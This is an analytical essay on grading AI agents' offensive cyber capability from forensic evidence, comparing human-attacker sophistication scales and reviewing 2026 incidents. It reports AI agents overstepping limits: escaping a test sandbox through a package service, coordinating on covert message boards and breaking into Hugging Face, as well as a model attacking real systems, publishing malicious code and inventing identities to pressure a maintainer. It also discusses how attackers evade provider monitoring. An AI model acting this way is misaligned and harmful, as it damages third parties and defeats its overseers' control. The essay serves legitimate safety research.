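# Grading an AI agent's offensive cyber capability from the forensics of real incidents

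## What it means to grade an attacker, and what evidence there is

Grading an attacker means estimating how skilled and well equipped an intruder is from what it did inside a computer system. Security analysts have long asked this about people, and several organisations have published sophistication scales, which use ordered levels to rate an attacker's skill, resources or both. The question now also arises for AI agents, which are AI models that run in a loop with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so that they can act over many steps. An agent's harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. In 2026 agents broke into real systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Break-ins leave logs, files and other traces, and incident forensics is the work of reconstructing an intrusion from them. Whether such a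 reconstruction can support a grade depends first on what an intrusion involves and what the grade is meant to measure.

### The stages of an intrusion

An intruder usually begins by finding out from outside which machines the target exposes to the internet, what software they run, and who works there. The intruder then gets in, perhaps with a stolen password or through a software flaw. A flaw unknown to the people who could fix it is called a zero-day. The first foothold is often an ordinary account on an unimportant machine, so the intruder tries to gain privileges, meaning the wider permissions of an administrator, and searches for passwords and keys. These allow lateral movement, the spread from the first machine to others in the network. Once the intruder reaches valuable data, the intruder steals, alters or destroys it. A careful intruder also tries throughout to avoid detection and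 leave no useful traces, which analysts call operational security.

The standard vocabulary for these steps comes from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation whose public catalogue, ATT&CK, sorts attackers' behaviour under 15 "tactics". A tactic is a goal, such as getting into the network or stealing account names and passwords. Each tactic is divided into techniques. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a tactic as the "why" of an action and a technique as the "how"; a "procedure" is the specific way one attacker carried out a technique. The current version, which MITRE's *Updates* (2026) dates to 13 October, has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks and cloud services. It also adds an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

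The number of techniques used in an intrusion is not a sound score of the attacker's capability. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, describe their catalogue of techniques as a record of known behaviour and warn against treating it as a checklist. One of their examples is a command that displays a computer's network settings. It falls under a technique in the catalogue because intruders run it, but support staff also run it all the time to fix connections. Tampering with a machine's firmware, the code that starts before the operating system, also has an entry and takes much rarer knowledge, yet a count gives both the same weight. Attackers can also perform a technique by running somebody else's software, so the entry alone does not distinguish the author of a tool from a person who downloaded it.

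ATT&CK's tactics have no fixed order, and a single intrusion may not include all of them, so they cannot serve as successive grades. The categories also change. In April 2026 MITRE split "defense evasion" into two tactics, so a count of tactics from 2025 is not directly comparable with one from today. ATT&CK gives graders a common name for each act, but they need another basis for judging how hard the act was and how well the attacker did it.

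### Capability, propensity and risk

A grade of offensive cyber capability measures what an agent can do when it tries. It doesn't measure the agent's propensity, which is whether it tries, or the risk, which is how much harm follows. Risk depends on the target's defences and who has access to the agent, among other things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, makes a similar distinction. In analysing how people could lose control of an AI system, it treats the system's capabilities, its propensity to use them harmfully and the opportunities in its environment as distinct conditions.

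A test in July 2026 shows how much these can differ. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, set agents a challenge on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for testing attackers or defenders. AISI left the internet open and switched off the developers' filters against misuse to see the most the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) places them in nine of that model's 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm.

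The model was the same in all 43 runs, but an investigator with the log of only one of the other 34 would have found no sign that it could mount a campaign of deception. Somebody who graded by damage would have given all 43 runs the same mark. The runs were not identical, and in some a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as impossible within the rules, though AISI also saw the behaviour where the agent had what it needed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated replications, the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would hurt real people.

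A single log also records only one of the ways a model might have behaved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which its models reached real systems from tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. One of them, an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5, stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real. When Anthropic reran the model from points within the same log, it carried on attacking in most of the reruns, so the original stop is not clear evidence that it was less inclined to attack than the other models. Unlike a developer, a victim cannot rerun an incident in this way.

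When investigators see an agent succeed at something, that establishes a minimum for its capability, but a failure, or an attack that never happened, doesn't establish a maximum.

### Who needs a grade

AI developers need a capability grade to decide on safeguards. Bengio and colleagues describe how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each define capability levels that call for stronger protections once a model reaches them. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both applied such protections because of the danger of biological and chemical weapons, without definitive evidence that their models had reached the relevant level. Anthropic did so because it could not rule this out. A developer in that position wants to know the most a model could do for a determined user. A real intrusion shows the minimum a model can do, which helps by ruling out the low grades.

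Strom and colleagues suggest that an organisation compare its defences with the catalogue and use the gaps to set spending priorities. An overall grade is of little use for this, because the organisation wants to know which steps agents do well. A skill profile, which grades each skill separately, is more useful. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* gives the example of phishing. If agents turn out to be especially good at it, the money should go to staff training and email filters.

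The same essay proposes that governments could require extra safeguards or access controls for a model that has given attackers substantial help in many incidents. Such a rule is harder to justify than the other two decisions because the government has to know what the attackers would have managed without the model.

### What each kind of evidence shows

In a controlled test, the evaluator sees every action, knows the starting conditions and can run the exercise again. Concluding that the agent would do as well against a real network is an inference, because a real network is more complex and may have people defending it. The AISI setup requires a second inference, from a model without its filters to the one the public can use.

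Investigators at the victim's end study real damage on a real network, and they can examine malware, logins and the times of commands directly. But they have to infer who or what carried out the attack. Sometimes the evidence of an AI is plain. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* describes LAMEHUG, malware that contacts a language model during the attack to obtain new code. Commands that arrive faster than any person could type them are another sign. Such clues establish that an AI took part, but not how much of the planning a human did or how many other targets the attacker tried and failed to enter.

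Provider telemetry, an AI company's own records of how people used its models, fills in much of that. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what a full activity log contains: the prompts, the outside material the model read, its written reasoning, its actions, and the inputs and outputs of the harness. The provider can see what a user asked for and what the model produced, but it often has to infer what then happened on the victim's network, unless it can match its records with forensic findings, as Google's threat intelligence group does. Providers also may not keep these records for long. When the paper was written, Anthropic kept ordinary inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing.

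Even a complete log that includes the model's reasoning does not settle what the model was trying to do. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had apparently attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' own statements did not support so strong a claim, given how much contrary evidence the models had passed over. A grader can rely more on what the agent did than on its explanation.

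Investigators occasionally gain access to an attacker's own machines. Gambit Security obtained the instructions, permissions file and project directory that one attacker had used with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Such material can show both what the human ordered and what the agent did, so it is the best evidence of how much each contributed. It is scarce, and it probably over-represents careless attackers, because careful ones do not leave their servers open to inspection.

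Most outsiders see none of this and rely on published incident reports, which directly show only what somebody chose to make public. Ezell and colleagues point out that public databases of AI incidents draw on news articles and voluntary submissions, and lack the activity logs, system details and information about tools that an investigator would need. ATT&CK has a related weakness because it also relies mainly on public reporting. It is hard to know how much is missing from the public record, but *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites a US Department of Justice finding that victims report only 15% of cybercrime to law enforcement.

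### Which sources will last

That essay divides the evidence somewhat differently, into six sources of intelligence on AI-driven attacks, and discusses whether each will last as models improve. It classes captured attacker files as incident forensics. Its assessment of each source follows.

| Source | Main blind spot | What may erode it |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled capability tests | Live defenders and complex real networks | Models master new tests soon after release |
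| Defenders' own use of AI to find flaws and probe networks | Attackers use other tools and face active defences | Commercial interests shape what companies publish |
| Open-source tools for AI-driven security testing | Stronger private tools | Makers may withhold or sell them, and models may write their own harnesses |
| Monitoring of underground forums | Sophisticated attackers, who rarely talk there | A move to private channels |
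| Incident forensics | Whether and how AI took part | Better operational security by agents and their users |
| Provider telemetry | Models that attackers run on their own machines | A move away from the big providers |

The essay is fairly optimistic that observers will keep a rough overview of what models can do, but pessimistic about whether they will see what skilled attackers actually do with them. Provider telemetry is the clearest of the six sources, but it is also among the most at risk because attackers can avoid it. They have reason to leave the commercial providers if open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, become comparably cost-effective, if safeguards get too strict, or if most attacks succeed without the best models. They can also split the work among several providers so that each sees only a fragment.

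These judgements come from one analyst, who argues from incentives and gives no figures on how many attackers have already moved. The direction seems right for criminals and states. It applies much less to the incidents that AISI and Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, in which an agent went beyond its task during a test. In those incidents, the evaluator or developer already had the full log, and no human attacker was choosing a provider for secrecy. After its first findings, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no cases of similar or worse severity beyond the four it already knew of. Such disclosures should remain a source of evidence as long as developers keep their logs and publish what they find, though they cover models under unusual conditions, usually with safeguards off.

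### The gap between tests and incidents

Bengio and colleagues identify the difficulty of reliably assessing AI's cyber capabilities as a major gap in the evidence. A benchmark overstates ability if the test questions were in the model's training data, and understates real-world risk if the testers fail to draw out everything the model can do. Outside groups using better harnesses have reportedly got more from some models than pre-release tests had shown. A benchmark can also understate risk when an agent fails at a step that a human would find easy, because an attacker working with the agent could complete that step and let it continue.

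Incident reports are limited evidence of an AI's offensive capability because they rarely isolate the AI's contribution. An increase in recorded attacks may be due to AI, or defenders may be detecting more of them. Within a single attack, according to Bengio and colleagues, people usually set the strategy, break the operation into manageable pieces and intervene when the model goes wrong, so the intrusion reflects both their skill and the model's.

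As of February 2026, nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a real attack from start to finish, but that has since changed. In the most serious of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed that summer, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database, all without human intervention. A grade for the agent in such a case doesn't need to account for a human partner in the attack, but it still has to allow for what people contributed by setting the goal, building the harness and running the model without its usual safeguards.

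## The scales analysts use to rate human attackers

Organisations that defend networks have graded human attackers since at least the mid-2000s, mainly to decide how much protection they need. In everyday use, the grade is often just the word "sophisticated". *Draw me like one of your French APTs* (2019), a conference paper on how the security industry describes intruders, criticises the word as an oversimplification because it ranks technical capability and resources together. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's name for a skilled intruder who stays with a target for a long time.) Published scales improve on the word by defining their levels, but most still combine skill with resources. This is the main difficulty in using them on an AI agent, which may have a lot of one and little of the other.

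### Grading by technique

The US Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) divides attackers into six tiers, grouped in pairs. Attackers in Tiers I and II mostly exploit flaws that are already public. Those in Tiers III and IV can discover new flaws. Those in Tiers V and VI can create flaws in otherwise secure products, for example by tampering with hardware before it reaches the customer.

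A Tier I attacker uses other people's code and plans, while a Tier II attacker can write tools for known flaws. Tier IV differs from Tier III mainly in scale, with larger, well-organised teams of criminal or state professionals. Tier V states can corrupt products during design, manufacture or delivery. Tier VI states can also use spies, bribery and physical access, and have the money and people to run many such operations at once.

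In the Defense Science Board's examples, a malicious email from a stranger is Tier I, and one that seems to come from somebody the target knows is Tier II. Flame, a complex piece of malware that became public in 2012, is Tier IV. The example for the top tiers is a Soviet operation that got 16 modified IBM typewriters into the US embassy in Moscow and the US mission in Leningrad between 1976 and 1984. The typewriters transmitted nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post. The United States learned of them only through a tip from another intelligence service, and finding the modification still took about 25 engineers with X-ray equipment, working six days a week. Victims may never notice an operation of this kind, so the top tiers are probably under-represented in any collection of incidents.

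To assign a tier, an analyst has to find out whether the flaws and tools were new, who made them, and how many operations the attacker can run at once. The logs of one intrusion can help answer the first two questions but contain very little evidence about the third.

STIX, a format for exchanging machine-readable threat reports between organisations, has a scale that is closer to pure skill because it records the attacker's resources in a separate vocabulary. *Threat Actor Sophistication*, a page from version 2.0 of the standard, explains that an innovative, highly skilled attacker may have very few resources, while one with minimal skill may have the resources of an organised crime ring. The scale has seven values: none, minimal, intermediate, advanced, expert, innovator and strategic. "None" describes a complete novice. "Strategic" describes an attacker who can influence supply chains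 to introduce vulnerabilities, much the same ability as Tier V.

*STIX 2.1* (2025), a draft of the format's later version from OASIS Open, the standards body that maintains it, also has a confidence field that runs from 0 to 100. Analysts can convert verbal ratings to this scale, where "low" covers 1 to 29, "medium" 30 to 69 and "high" 70 to 100. If an analyst cannot judge whether something is true, the field stays empty. This is useful in incident work because it distinguishes having no evidence about a skill from having evidence that the skill is doubtful.

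### Grading by commitment and resources

*Categorizing Threat* (Duggan, Thomas and colleagues, 2007) rates attackers on a "generic threat matrix" with eight levels, Level 1 being the most dangerous. The matrix covers physical attacks as well as hacking. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, designed it so that intelligence agencies could warn power companies about a group without naming it or revealing secrets.

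Three of the matrix's attributes describe commitment. Intensity is how far the attacker will go and what it will risk, stealth is how well it can keep its activities and organisation secret, and time is how long it can spend preparing. The other four describe resources: the number of technical staff, knowledge of computers, knowledge of physical systems, and access, which is the ability to place a member inside a restricted system. The matrix uses "tens of tens" to mean several small groups with limited communication between them.

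| Level | Intensity | Stealth | Time | Technical staff | Cyber knowledge | Physical knowledge | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | High | Years to decades | Hundreds | High | High | High |
| 2 | High | High | Years to decades | Tens of tens | Medium | High | Medium |
| 3 | High | High | Months to years | Tens of tens | High | Medium | Medium |
| 4 | Medium | High | Weeks to months | Tens | High | Medium | Medium |
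| 5 | High | Medium | Weeks to months | Tens | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 6 | Medium | Medium | Weeks to months | Ones | Medium | Medium | Low |
| 7 | Medium | Medium | Months to years | Tens | Low | Low | Low |
| 8 | Low | Low | Days to weeks | Ones | Low | Low | Low |

The overall level is a poor guide to hacking skill. A Level 2 attacker has medium cyber knowledge, while attackers at Levels 3 and 4 have high cyber knowledge, so ranking the eight levels by ability to break into computers would change their order. The level also depends on propensity as well as capability, so two groups with the same abilities can land on different levels because only one accepts the risk of prison.

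The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), from the US standards agency NIST, avoids that problem by rating intent and targeting on their own scales. Its capability scale has five levels, from "very low" to "very high", each defined in one sentence about expertise, resources and opportunities. At the highest level, the attacker has "a very sophisticated level of expertise", is well-resourced, and can support multiple successful attacks that are continuous and coordinated. At the lowest, all three are "very limited". No level describes an expert with no money. Organisations can adapt the tables, so a user could rate expertise and resources separately, but the results would then not be comparable with anyone else's.

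The US research organisation RAND (2024) built its scale for a study of how AI companies could protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The scale sorts operations into five "operational capacity" levels, OC1 to OC5, by their resources and capabilities. Rating the operation instead of the attacker suits incident work because a powerful agency may commit only a small part of its resources to any one target. RAND treats the levels as thresholds on a continuum, so two operations on either side of a threshold may be very similar.

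OC5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions. Such an operation is roughly comparable to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their expertise in cybersecurity, spying, physical operations and other fields is years ahead of the public state of the art, and they use access and infrastructure that a state has developed over decades.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* matches five levels of protection for research secrets to five levels of attacker capacity. The scale suits a company that picks the attacker it wants to withstand and then works out what defences it needs. An analyst has to work backwards from the commands in a log to the attacker's staff, time and money, which the log doesn't record.

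| Scale | What it grades | Levels | Highest level | Skill and resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Science Board | Attackers | 6 | States that combine hacking with military and intelligence operations, at scale | Combined |
| Duggan and colleagues | Attackers | 8 | Hundreds of technical staff, years to decades of preparation, expert knowledge | Separate attributes, combined in the level |
| NIST | Attackers | 5 | Very sophisticated, well-resourced, able to sustain coordinated attacks | Combined |
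| *Threat Actor Sophistication* | Attackers | 7 | Able to introduce flaws through supply chains | Separate |
| RAND | Operations | 5 | Comparable to 1,000 leading experts, years of work, up to $1 billion | Combined |

### From an incident to a level

A later Sandia report, *Cyber Threat Metrics* (Mateski, Trevino and colleagues, 2012), comes closest to a guide for this reverse step. It lists questions that an investigator can ask about an incident and the matrix attributes that each answer should bear on. Whether the attack was new, as with a zero-day, bears on the attacker's cyber knowledge, stealth, time and access. Whether antivirus software could already recognise the malware on the day the attack began bears on cyber knowledge and technical staff. The dates of the first activity, the last activity and the detection bear on intensity, stealth and time.

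One of the most useful criteria in these scales is how well protected the target was. Breaking into a fully updated network with strict access controls is much stronger evidence of skill than breaking into a neglected one.

The list shows an analyst what to examine but gives no rule for how far any answer should move the rating. Nearly every question is linked to several attributes, so one fact about the malware can raise the estimates of both knowledge and staff. Mateski and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker's size and composition may not be observable, in which case the analyst has to estimate them from statistics, intelligence or expert opinion.

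Analysts commonly use the Diamond Model to organise evidence of an intrusion before grading it. The model describes an intrusion by four features: the adversary, the capability the adversary used, the infrastructure it worked through (such as servers and internet addresses), and the victim. Analysts can then connect incidents that share a feature. For example, two victims that find traces of the same private server may have the same intruder.

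The security software company Elastic filled in the four features for the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. It named OpenAI's models, which were being tested, as the adversary. It listed OpenAI as a victim alongside Hugging Face because the models had exploited OpenAI's own systems on their way out. Under capability, it listed what the models did, including running code, collecting credentials and moving laterally.

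In the Diamond Model, "capability" means the methods an intruder used in a particular incident, which may be only part of what it could do. The model has no levels, so an amateur's copied script and a state's zero-day go into the same category, and the analyst still has to decide how difficult each was. This limits the model's use for grading, but it also lets the analyst record an AI intrusion without first assuming that the intruder resembles a human team.

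### Why one observation suggests the others

Analysts using these scales infer what they can't see from what they can, mostly by assuming that skill, money, staff and patience go together. For example, the Defense Science Board concludes from the complexity of the Flame software that a well-funded professional team most likely wrote it.

For people this is a sensible guess, because experts are scarce and expensive, and a large organisation can train them, let them specialise and pay for research that may not produce anything for years. Duggan and colleagues turn the guess into rules. Under these rules, attackers with more technical staff will "necessarily" have greater intensity, knowledge and access. One person or a small group will not have high knowledge, because they have little capacity to share information or run a research programme. An attacker with high cyber knowledge will not have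 low physical knowledge.

These rules are hard to reconcile with the rest of the Sandia report, which defines the attributes as not inherently dependent on one another and describes an analysis that found them mutually independent. The matrix doesn't fully follow the rules either. A Level 7 group has tens of technical staff but low knowledge, while a Level 6 attacker has only one or a few people but medium knowledge.

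The matrix relies heavily on the assumption, because it includes only eight of the 3,888 possible combinations of attributes. Five of the seven attributes have three settings, and the other two, time and technical staff, have four each (3⁵ × 4² = 3,888). An analyst whose attacker matches none of the eight is supposed to choose the most similar one.

Suppose a lone attacker has high cyber knowledge but the lowest setting on every other attribute. Under the rules, no such attacker exists. If one did, they would match Level 8 on six of the seven attributes and no other level on more than two. An analyst would therefore assign an expert hacker to Level 8, the bottom level, and anyone who saw only the level would expect a novice.

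An attacker can also be rated too high. When attacks overwhelmed Estonian websites in 2007, Duggan and colleagues judged that they could be the work of a high-level threat. They inferred high intensity from how long the attacks lasted and what had provoked them. They also estimated at least "tens of tens" of technical staff from the types of attack and the sharing of information. But many of the attacks came from ordinary computers, partly because somebody had posted instructions online. Duggan and colleagues warn that their rating assumes a single organisation. If several groups had acted separately, each would need its own rating, and some could be much lower.

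Other scales allow for attackers who rate high on one attribute and low on another. STIX rates skill separately from resources. Mateski and colleagues point out that MITRE's Cyber Prep method, a five-level relative of the Sandia matrix, includes attackers with high capability and low intent, a combination missing from the eight Sandia levels. They still see an advantage in a short list, because an analyst can quickly find the nearest match and it will usually be good enough. That seems fair when most attackers cluster near the listed profiles, but analysts would first have to check whether a new kind of attacker does too.

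### What a simple attack reveals

Even if skill and resources did rise together, an attacker's skill might not be visible in a log. The Defense Science Board writes that high-tier attackers use the simplest methods that will accomplish their objectives. They usually try ordinary exploits first, because using an advanced technique exposes it to defenders and ordinary activity helps them blend in with everybody else. A state agency that gets in with a stolen password may also have many zero-days that it didn't need, and the log would not record them.

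For human attackers too, an intrusion shows only their minimum capability, or capability floor. They may be capable of far more, especially if the victim was easy to enter. The Defense Science Board reports that the Pentagon's red teams, which attack its systems to test them, often disrupted exercises so badly that the organisers had to start again. The teams were small, had little time and used tools that anybody could download. Their success is better evidence of how weak the networks were than of the most the teams could do.

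The floor can also be too high if the analyst credits the attacker with somebody else's work. Low-tier attackers can use advanced tools once the tools' makers have exposed them, and the Defense Science Board found attack kits on sale for $40 to $4,000. States sometimes employ outside groups as proxies, which gives a middling group access to better methods than it could develop. Duggan and colleagues note that luck, such as an unprotected flaw or good timing, may let a Level 8 attacker achieve the same objective as a Level 1 attacker.

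So an analyst has to discount what the attacker borrowed and what the victim left open. The remaining skill may be modest even after a damaging break-in, but it is more reliable evidence than the overall level because it doesn't depend on assumptions about what else attackers of that kind can usually do.

### Whether two analysts would agree

A scale is of limited use if the grade depends on who assigns it. NIST defines reproducibility as "the ability of different experts to produce the same results from the same data". No one had tested the Sandia matrix for reproducibility as of 2012. A main purpose of the matrix was to make ratings consistent, but Mateski and colleagues wrote that threat analysis still depended on each analyst's experience, background and opinion. They proposed observing novices as they investigated threats and applied the rating system, then comparing them with experienced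 analysts in further studies.

RAND offers indirect evidence from a related task. It interviewed 32 experts, among them government security specialists and security staff at leading AI companies, and reports occasional significant disagreements. It also asked experts to estimate how feasible each method of attack would be for attackers at each of the five levels. It showed them draft scores, collected their objections and held workshops to discuss the scores in person. The published figures are rough averages of their opinions.

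This procedure is a reasonable way to reach a shared estimate, but it cannot measure how far experts agree independently, because they saw the drafts and heard each other's arguments. Most of them commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. An expert who did not comment on a score may have agreed with it or may have spent the time on another one. The experts were also judging what a given class of attacker could do, which is in one respect easier than deciding which class was responsible for an incident.

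The scales are worded loosely enough that analysts can easily disagree about the same attacker. NIST defines "high" expertise as "sophisticated" and "very high" expertise as "very sophisticated". It also provides scores from 0 to 100, but "moderate" covers 21 to 79, so two analysts could differ by more than 50 points and still report the same level.

The Defense Science Board report is slightly inconsistent about attackers who write their own tools for publicly known flaws. Its table puts them in Tier II, one of the two lowest tiers, but its introduction to the tiers places that ability in the middle group. Two careful readers could therefore use the report to classify the same attacker differently.

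Agreement between analysts is easier to measure for AI incidents than for most human ones, because the developer may have a complete log of the agent's actions. The developer could give the log to several analysts, ask each to assign a level independently, and compare the results. If the levels differed, the log would also make it easier to tell whether the analysts disagreed about the evidence or about the definitions of the levels.

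### Assumptions that an AI agent may break

An analyst who sees a person write a new exploit can usually assume that the same person can copy a file correctly and remember what worked an hour ago. An agent can perform expertly on some tasks but fail at others that a human of similar skill finds easy. In its account of the Hugging Face intrusion, Elastic lists strong technical moves followed by malformed or pointless commands. An agent's skill profile should therefore leave each skill blank until there is evidence for it, even if the agent has shown impressive related skills.

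Much of what analysts infer from an attacker's persistence depends on labour being scarce. When a human attacker works on a target around the clock for weeks, somebody is probably paying a team. An operator can run many copies of an agent at once, so the same activity may show only that the operator has a computing budget. It is also unclear whether a thousand copies of one model count as "hundreds" or "ones" in the Sandia matrix. The definition of OC5 handles this somewhat better because it compares an operation with what 1,000 experts could do, whether or not anybody employed them. The comparison is still difficult if the agent does the work of a hundred experts at one step and can't do the next.

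NIST expects attackers not to start attacks that they know are beyond them or that they do not expect to succeed. On that view, even a failed attempt is weak evidence of skill, since the attacker thought it had a chance. But an agent can try many variations with little effort, so an attempt may reveal almost nothing about its skill. If one variation works, the analyst should want to know how many came before it.

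The scales also depend on the attacker staying much the same over time. In OASIS Open's format, analysts can attribute a campaign to a threat actor and the threat actor to an identity, which works well for a group that keeps its members and habits from year to year. But an AI agent's model, harness, permissions and instructions can all change quickly. Unrelated criminals can use the same model, and a criminal can switch models halfway through an operation. A grade from one incident therefore applies to the particular combination used in that incident.

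Analysts who use Sandia's definition of knowledge have to choose whether to rate the human or the model, because Duggan and colleagues exclude any proficiency that an attacker finds or buys outside its own organisation. A novice who rents access to a capable model and uses it to break into a bank still has low knowledge by that definition. That rating is defensible for the novice, but an analyst who wants to know what the model can do has to treat the model as the attacker and subtract the human's contribution.

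Human attackers usually care about being caught. Sandia measures intensity by the consequences an attacker will accept, such as imprisonment or death, and assumes that people working alone or in very small groups are unlikely to sacrifice themselves. Neither imprisonment nor death applies to an AI agent, so it has no obvious place on that scale. Some agents may still try to stay hidden, because they were instructed to or because detection would stop them from finishing the task.

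A state agency uses a simple method partly to keep its better ones secret. An agent with no such reason may use its best method straight away, so its log would come closer to showing the limit of its ability than a state agency's would. But it may also stop at the first method that works. Encryption keys left on a victim's machine suggest that a human intruder lacks skill or discipline. An agent that leaves them there may be unable to cover its tracks, or it may never have tried.

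## What the logs of the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion show

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face with no human directing them. It is the best documented intrusion by AI agents, because Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside investigators each reconstructed it. Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, and Schneier (2026) quotes its summary at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI wrote a technical report based on its own systems and the models' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' transcripts and messages for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI.

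The accounts largely agree on what happened to Hugging Face's systems but differ on how many agents carried out the intrusion, what the agents were trying to do and whether they succeeded. All three points affect a grade of offensive capability.

### The test the agents were taking

The models were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent software with a particular vulnerability, which the agent has to use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' maximum capability. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. But the agents all installed software through the same internal package service, Artifactory, and they used it to get out of the sandbox.

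ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the intended vulnerability, and OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the tasks. Those 198 make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that the agents mentioned in their messages to one another. So the agents that took part in the intrusion were mostly ones that were stuck, rather than a random sample of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched.

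Agents in training had been leaving each other notes in Artifactory since May, and on 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call team advised that the run did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents overloaded the service and caused an outage. OpenAI then rebuilt it and fixed the flaw the agents had been using. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the agents had a new message board two days later, built in a completely different way.

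### From internet access to administrator

OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. According to its timeline, agents reached the public internet at 00:06 (UTC) on 8 July through another unknown flaw in Artifactory and were exchanging messages again by that afternoon. On 9 July they took control of a sandbox that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the internet. This gave them a machine outside OpenAI from which to run the rest of the campaign.

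At 09:41 on 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. At 04:38 the next morning, a Hugging Face production server disclosed some of its own passwords and keys to an agent. At 16:07, an agent ran its first command on a production worker, one of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face's users. Agents eventually ran code on 41 of these workers.

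Around midnight, one agent obtained administrator-level access to read the inventory of a cluster, a group of machines that Hugging Face manages together. Early on 12 July, agents created their own programs in other clusters, and one of these programs had control over the underlying machine. The agents went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

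Over the next day and a half, the agents joined Hugging Face's private network, downloaded a 731-megabyte private file belonging to a benchmark similar to ExploitGym, and copied four private code repositories. They also proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, but it never reached the live product. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. It found that they had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the two benchmarks, and found no access to other customer content.

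People had written the tasks, launched the runs and set each agent's computing budget. The instructions allowed the agents to use only the intended vulnerability. After that, the agents received new directions only from other agents. One coordinator with a large budget sent about 10% of all assignments on the message board while it was active, and others divided the Hugging Face attack into "lanes" and told agents which to join.

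Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI began its own investigation on 19 July, after an alert about agents attacking its internal systems. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes how OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials OpenAI had found and learned that they had already been revoked. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package service during its investigation. Hugging Face's records therefore contained a clue to the attacker's identity, but both companies' records were needed to confirm it.

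### Hugging Face's reconstruction

While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the Modal sandbox. It matched these against its own platform's logs and reconstructed about 17,600 actions, dating from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. It grouped them into about 6,280 clusters of related actions. The first action came about six hours before the time OpenAI gives for the first code execution on that sandbox, possibly because Hugging Face also counted the agents' submissions to the evaluation software running there.

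Hugging Face used language models for much of the log analysis. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because these contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of actions for each day: 3,779 on 9 July, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. About 28% of them therefore date from the first two days, before any Hugging Face server had disclosed its secrets. The total describes the campaign as seen from the agents' launchpad, and it would be a mistake to read it as 17,600 actions inside Hugging Face.

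Hugging Face told readers of its timeline that most of the agent's actions failed and "went nowhere" (Fortune, 2026). Those failures are hard to turn into a measure of skill, because an intruder has to make some requests that are refused to find out which ones work. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, was struck by the agent's caution. Every destructive command it sent to the cloud service included a setting that simulates the command without carrying it out.

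### Two models with different roles

Hugging Face could see the commands but not which model had produced each one. OpenAI could tell, and it attributes most of the intrusion to an internal research model that it never intended to release. That model is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to customers, but OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model and about 5% on Sol.

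The research model did the most important work, including finding the exposed credentials and getting the first secrets out of Hugging Face. One Sol agent ran code on a production worker by reproducing a technique another agent had already used. It read some information about that machine, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to gain wider access. Other Sol agents tested exposed credentials, created a repository and copied a few rows from private datasets.

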